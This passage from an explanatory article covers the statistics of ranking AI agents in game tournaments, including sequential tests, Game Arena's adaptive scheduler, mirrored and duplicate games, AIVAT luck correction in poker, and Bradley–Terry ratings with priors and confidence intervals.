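Programmers also test whether they can simplify the code without weakening the engine. For this, Fishtest checks whether the results fit a gain of 0.25 points better than a loss of 1.75. One such test, also from February 2026, ran for 517,472 games, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260208-1422* (2026). The simplified version lost 304 more games than it won but still passed, because its results fitted the gain better than the loss.

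Large differences need far fewer games. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for engine programmers, includes a test that compared a gain of 0 Elo points with a gain of 5. It ended after 4,186 games, with the new version scoring about 14 points better than the old one. The guide warns against relying on such estimates, because a test often reaches its upper limit just after a lucky run, when the score tends to exaggerate the advantage.

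Fishtest's values would be a poor choice for most tournaments between language models, where gaps of 100 points or more are common. In *sprt and margin of error*, Ajedrecista and Linscott advise engine programmers to use other values when they expect a gap of 60 to 70 points. An organiser who cares only about gaps of 100 points could test a gap of 0 against a gap of 100 and expect to play about 65 games per pair.

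### Game Arena's adaptive scheduler

An organiser can use a sequential test to decide when to stop a match between two agents. In a large round robin, the organiser also has to decide which pairs should keep playing. Plomecka and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle, describe how Game Arena chooses these pairs separately for each of its ten kinds of game.

Each pair of models starts with a target number of games. In chess and most of the other games, the target is 20 with each model moving first, or 40 in all. About every four minutes, the scheduler fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results so far and calculates its confidence in the order of each pair:

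confidence = Φ(|difference in estimated strength| / standard error of the difference)

Here Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. The confidence is 50% when two models have the same estimated strength and 97.7% when the difference between their estimates is twice its standard error. The estimates use every result in that kind of game, so results against other models can clearly order two models that have rarely met.

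A cubic rule then converts confidence into a new target. Up to 95% confidence, the target does not change. Above that, the share of the target that remains is

1 − x³, where x = (confidence − 0.95) / 0.05

| Confidence in the order | Share of the target that remains | Games left from a target of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or less | 100% | 20 |
| 97% | 93.6% | 18 |
| 98% | 78.4% | 15 |
| 99% | 48.8% | 9 |
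| 99.9% | 5.9% | 1 |

The scheduler requests more games only if the pair has played fewer than the new target. If later results reduce the confidence, the target rises again and the pair can resume playing.

This method checks the results repeatedly, and it has no limit like Wald's to guarantee the error rate. Plomecka and colleagues use the confidence figure to guide scheduling and do not claim it is an accurate probability. The cubic rule offers some protection, because a pair with 98% confidence still keeps more than three quarters of its target.

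Playing every scheduled pair up to its full target would have taken 384,200 games by November 2026. The scheduler used 147,015, or 61.7% fewer, which cut the cost from $3.807 million to $1.438 million. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other played 95.6% of their full target on average, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 15.5%. Adding the 16 models that joined after the first release took 81,636 games instead of 223,160.

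These savings depend on the full targets, which are somewhat arbitrary. Plomecka and colleagues state that the targets are operational settings, not the result of a statistical calculation. If they had chosen targets half as large, the same number of games would have been a much smaller saving. The 61.7% saving is therefore relative to one particular plan, and does not show how many games an accurate ranking needs.

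A counting error also inflated the savings in two kinds of team game. The scheduler counted each game between teams of two as four separate results, so its estimates looked more certain than they were and it stopped too early. The error did not affect the other eight kinds of game, where the saving was 61.9%. Even if every pair in the two team games had played its full target, the saving across all ten kinds would have been 53.3%.

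### Does the scheduler keep the ranking accurate?

Plomecka and colleagues could not compare the scheduler with a full round robin in all ten kinds of game, because the missing games would have cost another $2.369 million. They relied instead on simulations and one earlier chess tournament.

In the simulations, the true strengths were known and each pair could play up to 40 games. The scheduler saved 61.6% of the games with 10 models and 76.3% with 50. It saves more in larger fields because each pair has more opponents in common. The full round robin was still slightly more accurate. With 50 models, it put about 17 of the 1,225 pairs (1.4%) in the wrong order, while the scheduler misordered about 29 (2.3%). A plain round robin limited to the same number of games as the scheduler did worse than the scheduler.

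When the scheduler's confidence in a pair's order exceeded 95%, that order was correct 99.87% of the time. But the simulation generated its results from the same Bradley–Terry model that the scheduler uses to estimate strength. Real agents may do unusually well or badly against particular opponents, and the simulation cannot show how much that matters.

Plomecka and colleagues tested the scheduler on real games from the chess tournament, in which 18 models had played a round robin of 6,120 games, 40 for each pair. They ran the scheduler on the recorded results 200 times, shuffling the order of each pair's games each time. They then compared its rankings with those from the same number of games spread evenly over all pairs.

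| | Scheduler | Same number of games, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Games used, out of 6,120 | 1,462 | 1,462 |
| Pairs in the same order as in the full tournament | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| Same, for the six pairs within 40 Elo points | 75.2% | 61.1% |
| Runs with the same top five models | 100% | 54.5% |
| Typical error in the ratings | 36.2 points | 34.1 points |

The scheduler produced its ranking with 24% of the full tournament's games, while spreading the games evenly took about 60% to match it. The scheduler's ratings were no more accurate, though, because it orders close pairs better but measures large gaps less well.

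The scheduler was also no better at finding the winner. It ranked the full tournament's second-placed model first in 77.5% of runs, compared with 47% when the games were spread evenly. However, the full tournament is weak evidence of which of its top two models is better, because it separated them by only 6.7 Elo points, with a 95% interval from −62 to +67. By the formula for a fixed number of games, detecting a gap that small would take more than 16,000 games between the two models if none were drawn.

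## Getting more information from each game

The formulas for the number of games assume that every game adds independent evidence. Games that share an opening, a deal of cards or some other source of luck may add much less. An organiser can get more information from each game by pairing games so that their luck cancels, or by estimating the luck and subtracting it from the result.

### Effective sample size

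Two deterministic programs play the same game every time they start from the same opening with the same sides, so a score of 1,000–0 is no more evidence than 1–0. In both cases the effective sample size, which is the number of independent games that would give an equally precise estimate, is one.

Most agents vary their play, so repeated games from one opening are related without being identical. Suppose an organiser plays n games in groups of m, with one opening for each group. If σ² is the variance of a single game's score and ρ is the correlation between two games in the same group, then

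variance of the average score = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)
effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to 200 games between equal agents, with 20 games from each of ten openings and no draws.

| Correlation within an opening (ρ) | Effective sample size | Standard error of the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 0.1 | 69 | 6.0 points |
| 0.3 | 30 | 9.1 points |
| 1 | 10 | 15.8 points |

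More games from the same ten openings would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size stays below 10/0.3, or about 33, however many games the agents play. If they played 200 games from 200 different openings, the effective sample size would be 200.

When the groups are equal in size, an organiser can estimate the standard error without knowing ρ by treating each group's average as one result. Suppose an agent plays four games from each of ten openings and wins 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which is 24 wins out of 40. The win rates for the ten openings have a standard deviation of 0.357, so the standard error of the overall 60% is 0.357/√10, or 11.3 percentage points. The usual formula for 40 independent games gives 7.7 points, so these 40 games provide about as much information as 19 independent ones.

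To bootstrap these results correctly, the organiser draws ten openings at random with replacement, keeps all four games from each, and recalculates the win rate. Repeating this thousands of times gives the confidence interval. Drawing 40 games individually would separate games that share an opening and make the interval too narrow. With only a few openings, even the correct method tends to give intervals that are slightly too narrow.

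The right group to resample may be a whole match, or every match that shares a random seed, the number that fixes a game's shuffles and dice. In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 480 three-player matches of strategy board games. Each match produces three pairwise results, but the researchers resampled whole matches because these results are not independent: a player who comes first has beaten both of the others. The two leading entrants, which ran the same model in different software, finished above 75.6% and 75.4% of their opponents. The 95% interval for this 0.2-point lead was −8.6 to 9.3 points. In a separate comparison of such software, each set of four matches shared a seed, so the researchers resampled the 18 sets instead of the 72 individual matches.

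Counting each team game as four results, as Game Arena's scheduler did, is the opposite mistake. Within a team game, it halves the width of a confidence interval without adding any evidence. Plomecka and colleagues calculated that it would shrink the average interval on the overall leaderboard from 13.8 to 12.7 Elo points, although only two of the leaderboard's ten kinds of game have teams. They also simulated the scheduler on a word-guessing team game. Of the pairs it rated at least 95% certain, 1.68% were in the wrong order when it counted each game four times, and 0.26% when it counted each game once.

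### Mirrored games

Games that share a starting position can also be worth more than independent ones, if the agents exchange sides. Let s be the amount by which agent A's expected score exceeds one half because of its skill. Let b be the advantage that the starting position gives to A's side in the first game, and let e₁ and e₂ be the remaining luck in each game. A's scores are then

first game: x₁ = ½ + s + b + e₁
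second game: x₂ = ½ + s − b + e₂

The average, (x₁ + x₂)/2, is ½ + s + (e₁ + e₂)/2, because b cancels. Half the difference, (x₁ − x₂)/2, is b + (e₁ − e₂)/2, which measures the advantage of the starting position and not skill, because s cancels.

Suppose two equal agents, A and B, play from positions in which the favoured side wins 90% of the time. If they play two games from unrelated positions, with sides assigned at random, the variance of A's average score is 0.125. If they play a mirrored pair, which is two games from the same position with sides swapped, the variance is 0.045, so the organiser needs only 36% as many games for the same precision. The correlation within the pair, as used in the formula for effective sample size, is −0.64. It is negative because the position favours A in one game and B in the other.

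Even with mirroring, a lopsided position gives less information than a balanced one. An agent that would win 60% of games from balanced positions wins about 93% from the favoured side here and 14% from the other, if its advantage in Elo points stays the same. Its average is only 53.7%. Showing that it is stronger takes nearly three times as many games from mirrored lopsided positions as from balanced ones, and between seven and eight times as many without mirroring.

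In Dark Hex, the first mover wins 61.6% of games, so an agent that always moved first would appear about 82 Elo points stronger than an equal opponent. Giving each agent the first move in half of the games removes this bias, but it reduces the variance by only about 5% because 61.6% is not far from 50%.

Four in a Row is an extreme case, because the first player can always force a win. Two perfect agents would split every mirrored pair 1–1, but without mirroring, the result of each game would depend only on who started. Language models are far from perfect at it. The 39 models' ratings at this game span about 995 Elo points, which would be impossible if the first player always won and each model started half of its games.

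Exchanging sides between two games cancels an average first-move advantage, but cancelling the luck of a particular shuffle or random map also requires the same seed in both games. Plomecka and colleagues explain that Game Arena's scheduler uses one seed for both. If a pair of models has played only one of the two games, the scheduler keeps the other on its list even when the results so far identify the stronger model with confidence.

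The analysis then has to keep the two games of each mirrored pair together. When Plomecka and colleagues resampled pairs instead of single games, the intervals became 12% narrower in a bargaining game and 10% narrower in poker. Narrowing the intervals that much by playing more games would take about 28% more games of bargaining or 23% more of poker.

### Scoring games in pairs

Stockfish's Fishtest sorts each mirrored pair into one of five categories by how many points the new version of the engine scored. The table shows an invented test of 100 pairs from openings that strongly favour one side.

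| Points from the pair | Results | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two losses | 0 |
| ½ | A loss and a draw | 8 |
| 1 | A win and a loss | 60 |
| 1 | Two draws | 20 |
| 1½ | A win and a draw | 12 |
| 2 | Two wins | 0 |

The new version scores 102 points out of 200, or 51%, from 72 wins, 60 draws and 68 losses. Treating each game as a separate result gives a standard error of 3.0 percentage points. Treating each pair of games as one result reduces it to 1.1 points, because most pairs end level and the results vary much less. Single-game scoring would need about seven times as many games to reach the same standard error. Real openings are usually less lopsided than these, so the saving is smaller.

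According to Stockfish's documentation, Fishtest also uses the gap between the two calculations to estimate how unbalanced its openings are. In the invented test, a single game has a variance of 0.175, so two unrelated games would have a total variance of 0.350, but the pairs have a variance of only 0.050. The difference of 0.300 is twice the average of b², so b is about 0.39. A typical opening in this test therefore gives one side an expected score of about 89%.

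Unbalanced openings can be useful to engine testers because strong engines draw so many games from balanced ones. A moderately unbalanced opening gives the better engine a chance to win from the favored side and draw from the other.

### Duplicate poker

Poker players measure results in big blinds, the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards. A strong professional wins about five big blinds per 100 hands. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports results from a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em that a program played against itself. The standard deviation was about 13 big blinds per hand, or 130 per 100 hands. At that level of variation, a professional would need to play about 260,000 hands before a win rate of five big blinds per 100 hands exceeded the 95% margin of error.

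Experiments with people rarely last that long. In 2015 the program Claudico lost to four professionals by more than nine big blinds per 100 hands. The match lasted 80,000 hands over seven days, but Burch and colleagues describe the result as only on the edge of statistical significance. A standard deviation of 130 gives a standard error of 4.6 for that many hands, so the loss was about two standard errors.

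Duplicate poker mirrors the cards. The organiser deals the same shuffled deck twice and swaps the players' seats for the second deal, so each player gets both the good and the bad hand. With more than two players, the seats rotate. Softmax, an AI company that runs poker games between language-model agents, plays every deal twice and moves each agent halfway round the table for the second hand.

The method works only if the agents do not remember the first hand when they play the second. A person might recognise the cards. In Game Arena's poker, a model can read the earlier hands of its session, so the two copies of a deal must go in different sessions.

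Duplicate deals remove less luck than one might expect, as the 10% improvement in Game Arena's poker suggests, because hands that start with the same cards soon diverge. One player may fold a weak hand at once, while another who is dealt the same cards calls and wins a large pot on the last card.

### Subtracting an estimate of luck

AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, estimates how much luck each player had in a hand and subtracts it from the result. The estimates do not have to be accurate for the adjusted average to be right.

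In a toy game, an agent gets a high card or a low card, equally often. It wins 8 chips with the high card and loses 6 with the low one, so its true average is a gain of 1 chip per hand. Before the match, the evaluator guesses that a high card is worth 10 chips and a low card −10. The correction for each hand is the average of these guesses, which is zero, minus the guess for the card dealt.

| | High card | Low card | Average |
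|---|---|---|---|
| Chips won | +8 | −6 | +1 |
| Correction | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Adjusted result | −2 | +4 | +1 |

The adjusted results have the same average as the chips but vary less. Their standard deviation is 3 instead of 7, so the evaluator needs less than a fifth as many hands. With perfect guesses, +8 and −6, the adjusted result would be +1 on every hand. With the original guesses reversed, it would be +18 or −16, a much worse measure of a single hand, but the average would still be +1. The average correction is always zero because the evaluator uses the true chance of each card to calculate the average guess.

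AIVAT applies the same idea to the players' own random choices. A good poker program bluffs with a certain probability, and the opponent may happen to hold a strong hand when it does. If the evaluator knows the program's probability for every action, it can treat the choice to bluff like the deal of a card. It can also average over all the private cards the program might have held, because the opponent could not see them and would have acted the same way whichever it held.

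The table shows the gain from each step in Burch and colleagues' million hands, where the big blind was two chips.

| Method | Standard deviation per hand | Hands needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 26.0 chips | 100% |
| Correcting for the cards | 21.3 chips | 67% |
| Also averaging over private cards | 16.1 chips | 38% |
| Full AIVAT | 8.1 chips | 10% |

So most of the saving depends on knowing how at least one player chooses its actions. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation when its value estimates were nearly perfect. It removed 48% to 75% against an opponent that called or raised at random, for which the estimates were less suitable.

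AIVAT can also reverse the apparent result of a match. The program Pluribus played 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals and lost 7 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 8.8. AIVAT adjusted this to a win of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5.

The proof that AIVAT is unbiased requires the evaluator to fix the value estimates before seeing the hands. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) instead chose the estimates after seeing the Pluribus hands. For each of the 14 players, they could "prove" both that the player was winning and that the player was losing, with p-values below 10^−60. They know of no published result with this mistake, and they do not dispute the original finding about Pluribus.

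Kim and Sandholm also propose giving less weight to hands for which the luck estimate is uncertain. This cut the number of hands needed by about 27% compared with counting chips, and by 43% compared with using the same estimates unweighted. The second figure is larger because the estimates were poor, and without the weights they were noisier than counting chips. The weights can introduce a bias, which Kim and Sandholm estimated to be small in this case.

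### The GTO Wizard benchmark

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), published in March by the poker-training company GTO Wizard, uses AIVAT to test language models. Each model played 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against the company's own program, which is far stronger than any of them. The company knows its program's probabilities for every action, so it can use AIVAT without knowing how the language models choose their actions. Provost and colleagues report that AIVAT reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of ten.

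Their main results table shows error bars of one standard error for the GPT-5 models and 95% margins for the others. The margins below are all 95%, calculated from the standard errors in the appendix. All results are in big blinds per 100 hands.

| Model | Chips won | Adjusted for luck | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | ±6.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | ±7.3 |
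| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −22.2 | −18.2 | ±7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | ±8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12.5 | −22.3 | ±10.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | ±4.5 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 won chips from one of the strongest poker programs in the world, but after the adjustment for luck, both were clearly losing. According to the appendix, GPT-5.4 won 29.1 big blinds per 100 hands against the cards the program actually held, but would have averaged only 5.5 against all the cards the program might have held. Good cards accounted for another 9.6, and favourable random choices by the program for 13.8. Subtracting these from 5.5 leaves about −17.8.

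The adjusted results are still too noisy to rank the best models. GPT-5.3 leads GPT-5.4 by 1.8 big blinds, but the standard error of that difference is 4.8. The first five models in the table are all within about one standard error of the leader. The gap between GPT-5.3 at extra high reasoning and Gemini 3.1 Pro is nearly four standard errors, so their order is clear.

Needing fewer hands also saves money. GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands cost $1,915. Getting the same precision from chips alone would have taken ten times as many hands and cost about $19,000.

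### PokerBattle.ai

PokerBattle.ai, a 2025 poker event for language models, had a similar number of hands but ranked the models by their winnings. Nine models each started with $100,000 in play money and played no-limit hold'em for five days, with blinds of $10 and $20. They played 3,799 hands, according to tbreak's *AI Bots Played Poker for 5 Days. Here’s Who Won*. OpenAI's o3 finished first with a profit of $36,691, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $33,641 and Grok with $28,796, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*.

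o3 led Claude by $3,050, or 152.5 big blinds. Over 3,799 hands, that is about four big blinds per 100 hands. The Pluribus match gives a rough estimate of the luck involved. Its standard error of 8.8 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands implies a standard deviation of 88 big blinds per 100 hands. With that standard deviation, the standard error over 3,799 hands is about 14 for one player (88/√37.99) and about 20 for the difference between two players.

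The lead is a fifth of its standard error, so two equally good players would finish at least that far apart about 84% of the time.

The true standard error was probably larger. Pluribus played at six-player tables with stacks of 100 big blinds, while PokerBattle.ai had nine players at a table and its stacks could grow. Van der Hoeven's *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro committed 500 big blinds, or $10,000, in one hand against o3. That is more than three times o3's final lead over Claude.

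The event gives better evidence that o3 could beat this field as a whole. o3 won about 48 big blinds per 100 hands, more than three standard errors above zero, although the best of nine results probably includes some good luck. Much of the money came from one very weak opponent, Meta's Llama 4, which lost its entire $100,000. The other models tried to play more hands against it.

Van der Hoeven reports that Victoria Livschitz, a poker player who analysed the hands, also considered the sample too small for firm conclusions about results, but large enough to show patterns in how the models played. She found that they were competent before the shared cards appeared, but afterwards they sometimes misread their own hands and rarely bluffed on purpose. A few thousand hands contain many more decisions than large pots, so analysts can identify habits sooner than they can tell who is winning.

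Claude and o3 would have needed about 370,000 hands, or about 16 months at the event's pace, for a lead of four big blinds per 100 hands to exceed its 95% margin. A tenfold reduction would bring that down to 37,000 hands, but to achieve it with AIVAT, the organiser would have needed to know the probabilities with which at least one model chose its actions. Correcting only for the cards would still require about 250,000 hands, based on the one-third reduction that Burch and colleagues measured in two-player poker.

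## Ranking agents that faced different opponents

Removing luck from single games makes each agent's results more precise, but two agents' results still aren't comparable if they met different opponents. Organisers often can't avoid this, because Swiss pairings depend on earlier results, adaptive schedules give close pairs more games, and in a continuing tournament new agents join as others leave.

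### Three equal records

In an invented tournament, four agents each play 20 games without draws. Each row shows one agent's wins.

| Agent | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Wins over D | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 3 | 4 | 13–7 |
| B | 6 | – | 3 | 4 | 13–7 |
| C | 1 | 1 | – | 11 | 13–7 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 1–19 |

A, B and C have the same record, but a win count ignores how strong their opponents were. C got 11 of its 13 wins against D, which lost to almost everyone, and won only two of its eight games against A and B. A and B had much harder schedules than C because they played 12 of their 20 games against each other.

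### The Bradley–Terry fit

In the Bradley–Terry model, an agent i with strength π_i beats an agent j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j). The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*. The likelihood is the probability of all the observed results under a given set of strengths. It has one factor for every game:

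likelihood = product over all i and j of (π_i / (π_i + π_j))^(wins of i over j)

For example, A's 3–1 score against C contributes (π_A/(π_A + π_C))³ × π_C/(π_A + π_C). The maximum-likelihood strengths are those that maximize the whole product. Only ratios between strengths matter, so the scale is arbitrary.

At the maximum, the strengths predict exactly as many wins for each agent as it actually had. Zermelo's method reaches this point by repeating one step:

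new strength = old strength × actual wins / predicted wins

All four agents start with a strength of 1, which predicts ten wins for each. A, B and C each won 13, so their strengths rise to 1.3, and D's falls to 0.1. These strengths predict 15.1 wins for C, which played 12 games against the weak D, but 11.7 each for A and B. The next step therefore lowers C's strength and raises A's and B's. The table scales the strengths so that C's is always 1.

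| Round | A and B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.077 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 1 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 2.08 | 1 | 0.070 |
| Final | 3.38 | 1 | 0.074 |

The strengths settle after a few dozen rounds. A and B end up about 211 Elo points above C and would each beat it in 77% of games, although all three have the same record. Newman gives a slightly different step that reaches the same answer faster, taking an average of 12 rounds in tests with 1,000 simulated players, compared with 1,270 for Zermelo's.

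If every pair plays the same number of games, the fit ranks the agents by win total, because a stronger agent then has more predicted wins. When schedules differ, the fitted ranking can differ from the order of win totals. The fit can also compare agents that never met, through their common opponents.

### Why a perfect record has no finite rating

If an agent wins all seven of its games against opponents of strength 1, the likelihood of that record always increases with the agent's strength.

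| Strength | Elo lead over its opponents | Probability of seven wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 400 | 51% |
| 100 | 800 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 99.3% |

An agent that wins every game has an infinite estimated strength, because a higher strength always fits its results better. The estimate for an agent that loses every game is zero, which is minus infinity on the Elo scale.

*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives the condition for a finite and unique fit. The network of wins must be strongly connected, meaning that however the agents are divided into two groups, some agent in each group has beaten an agent in the other. An unbeaten agent is the simplest violation, because it forms a group of one that no other agent has beaten. Two leaders that lose only to each other also break the condition, as do two groups that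 never play each other. A knockout without draws never meets it, because the champion is always unbeaten.

A single draw can make the rating finite. Most fits count a draw as half a win for each side, so an agent with six wins and a draw against average opponents has odds of 6.5 to 0.5, which puts its rating 446 points above theirs.

Researchers sometimes drop the agents that break the condition, which in a tournament could mean leaving out the winner. Newman, for example, removed three monkeys from a study of dominance among 66 vervet monkeys.

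### What a prior adds

The usual remedy is a prior or a penalty that makes extreme strengths less plausible. Newman puts a uniform prior on each agent's chance of beating an average agent. This is equivalent to giving every agent one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent. These games connect the whole field, so a finite fit always exists. An agent that goes 7–0 against average opponents has 8 to 1 odds of beating another one, or a rating of 361.

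A common alternative is a bell-shaped (normal) prior. Game Arena's scheduler uses one with a standard deviation of about 174 Elo points. The table shows the rating of an unbeaten agent under different priors, with all its opponents fixed at the average rating.

| Prior | Rating after 7–0 | Rating after 12–0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | Infinite |
| One imaginary win and one imaginary loss | 361 | 446 |
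| Normal, standard deviation 174 | 242 | 306 |
| Normal, standard deviation 347 | 413 | 484 |

The same seven wins give a rating of 242, 361 or 413, depending on the prior, because the games show only that the agent is probably well above its opponents. A published rating for an unbeaten agent therefore means little unless the organiser also states the prior.

The prior can also change the order. Suppose one agent goes 3–0 and another goes 18–2, both against average opponents. Without a prior, the first has an infinite rating, so it ranks higher. With the two imaginary games, the first is rated 241 and the second 321, so the second ranks higher.

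Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, proposes four tests for a fair prior. The prior should treat all teams alike, treat winning and losing symmetrically, be a proper probability distribution, and stay the same for the remaining teams when one is removed. A flat prior on the ratings is not a proper distribution, and it gives the same infinite estimates as using no prior. The normal prior passes all four tests, and so does a family of priors that includes the one Newman uses. An organiser who uses one of these priors still has to choose its width. They can base it on the spread of ratings in earlier tournaments, and should do so before seeing who is unbeaten.

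### Intervals for ratings and for ranks

Analysts usually bootstrap the ratings by refitting the model to each resample of the games. The middle 95% of an agent's refitted ratings is the 95% confidence interval for its rating.

As with win rates, resampling fails for a perfect record because there are no losses to draw. Without a prior, every resample gives an infinite rating. With the two imaginary games and average opponents, every resample gives 361, so the interval has no width. The exact interval for seven wins is more informative. It runs from 59% to 100%, which on the Elo scale is a lead of at least 63 points with no upper limit.

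The same problem can affect part of an agent's record. In Game Arena, Claude Opus 5 won all four of its checkers games against GPT-5.6 Sol. Plomecka and colleagues resample within each pair, so those games are 4–0 in every resample. Both agents' ratings also depend on other results, but these four games add no spread to the intervals, even though four wins are compatible with a true win probability as low as 40%.

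One-sided games also measure a rating poorly. The information a game gives about the difference between two ratings is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the win probability. This is 0.25 for an even game and 0.0099 for one that the favourite wins 99% of the time. In Game Arena's checkers ratings, the interval for last-placed Grok 4.3 is 248 points wide, compared with about 50 for GPT-5.5, which ranks seventh.

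To compute a 95% interval for an agent's rank, the analyst ranks all the agents in each resample and takes the middle 95% of that agent's ranks. This interval can be wide even when the agent's rating is measured precisely, if several other agents have similar ratings. It can also be narrow when the rating is less precise, as long as no other agent is rated close to it.

### Game Arena's ten-game leaderboard

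In November 2026, Plomecka and colleagues published a single leaderboard of 39 models across Game Arena's ten games. Each game has the same total weight, so poker, with 29,932 plays, counts as much as chess, with 8,838.

| Rank | Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 424.1 | 416.2 to 431.6 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 361.1 | 354.3 to 368.1 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 356.1 | 348.6 to 363.5 |
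| 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 313.3 | 306.1 to 320.8 |
| 5 | GPT-5.5 | 283.6 | 276.5 to 290.1 |
| 6 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 278.4 | 271.6 to 285.2 |
| 14 | GPT-6.1 Terra | 210.6 | 203.2 to 217.5 |
| 15 | GPT-5.4 | 208.1 | 201.4 to 213.8 |
| 16 | GPT-6 Sol | 201.7 | 194.3 to 208.1 |
| 17 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 201.4 | 192.8 to 210.2 |
| 18 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 201.4 | 195.0 to 206.5 |
| 39 | GPT-6 Luna | 77.8 | 69.4 to 86.0 |

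Gemini 4 Carbon is clearly first. Its 63-point lead is several times the margin of error and corresponds to an expected score of about 59% against the second-placed model. The order of Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 is uncertain because they are 5 points apart and the 95% margin for the difference between neighbouring models is about 10 points. The two would swap places in roughly one resample in six. GPT-6 Astra is clearly fourth.

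Ratings in the middle of the table are close together. GPT-5.4 played 10,636 games and has one of the narrowest intervals, at 12.4 points, but that interval overlaps those of five other models. Gemini 4 Carbon played only 3,739 games and has a wider interval, but its rank is clear. Across the whole table, the results separate 693 of the 741 pairs of models but only 11 of the 38 pairs of neighbours. Most of the order is therefore reliable, but a difference of one place usually doesn't show which model is stronger.

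Plomecka and colleagues also recalculated the ranking with six other methods of combining the ten games, such as averaging each model's ranks. Between 20 and 31 of the 741 pairs of models changed order, and no model moved more than five places. The same four models stayed on top under every method but one, which put GPT-5.5 fourth and GPT-6 Astra fifth. The same four also stayed on top when the researchers left out any one game.

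The top three models have not played poker, because the poker results were last updated before they joined. Restricting the fit to the 26 models with results in all ten games changed the order of only five of their 325 pairs.

### Ratings that depend on the field

The first version of the leaderboard had 23 models. By November, 16 more had joined, and 15 of the original models had not changed. To keep the scale steady, Plomecka and colleagues fixed the average rating of those 15, but individual ratings still moved. GPT-5.5 fell from 310.6 to 283.6, below its original interval of 302.2 to 319.3, and GPT-5.4 mini rose by 19 points.

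That interval was calculated correctly, but it measured only the uncertainty from replaying the same schedule against the same opponents, and the newcomers changed both. Ranks were steadier than ratings. Only two of the 105 pairs among the 15 models changed order, and no model moved more than one place within that group.

The software around a model matters even more. Eight of the original models entered again with an updated interface to the games, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 101 points. The rating applies to the model and its software together, so changing either one makes a new agent.

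### One number for different abilities

A single rating also averages over different abilities. In the first leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost equal ratings, 247.0 and 243.3, but their results against each other varied widely from game to game. Across checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, Opus 5 won 54 of their 68 games and lost 13. It lost all eight of their chess games and also lost at poker, by 118 sessions to 82.

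Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten strategy board games. GPT-5.6 Terra, running in OpenAI's Codex software, finished above 50.2% of its opponents on average, which suggests it is an average player. It finished above 75.0% of opponents in *Century*, *Brass* and *Ark Nova*, but only 36.8% in *Azul*, *Harmonies* and *Carcassonne*. Each entrant played each board game only 12 times, so luck explains part of the gap.

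Agents still differ in general strength in both studies. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the entrants on nine games, that ranking correctly predicted the order of 83.9% of pairs in the tenth. An overall rating is useful for choosing an agent that will face a similar mixture of tasks, but less useful for choosing one for a single game.

### Cycles

Even within one game, it may be impossible to describe each agent's strength with a single number. Suppose A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. In a round robin, each wins half its games on average, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives them equal strengths and predicts 50% for every pairing. Each prediction is wrong by 20 percentage points, and playing more games makes the error easier to detect but does not reduce it.

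In such a field, the choice of entrants can decide the winner. If someone enters a copy of C, B gains another opponent it usually beats, and A gains another it usually loses to. With an equal number of games per pair, B wins 57% of its games, each C wins 50% and A wins 43%. B comes first although nobody's play has changed. A copy of A would put C first, and a copy of B would put A first. This matters in AI tournaments because a developer may enter several versions of one model.

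Luck also produces cycles, so a cycle in the results may not reflect the agents' true win rates. If three equal agents play one game per pair without draws, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, a chance of 25%. If A beats B in 60% of games and B beats C in 60%, the Bradley–Terry model implies that A beats C in 69%, and the chance of a cycle is still 22%.

In *Who is a Better Player*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models play round robins at five games, with one game per pair, and repeated each round robin three times. They counted loops of wins, including long ones, and found an average of eight in chess and 93 in Gomoku, a game of lining up five stones. They interpret the loops as a sign of unstable play. We can't tell from their results whether the loops are real or due to luck, because 20 equal models would produce an average of 285 three-way loops by chance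 if there were no draws. The low count in chess may be partly due to draws, which they left out when counting loops.

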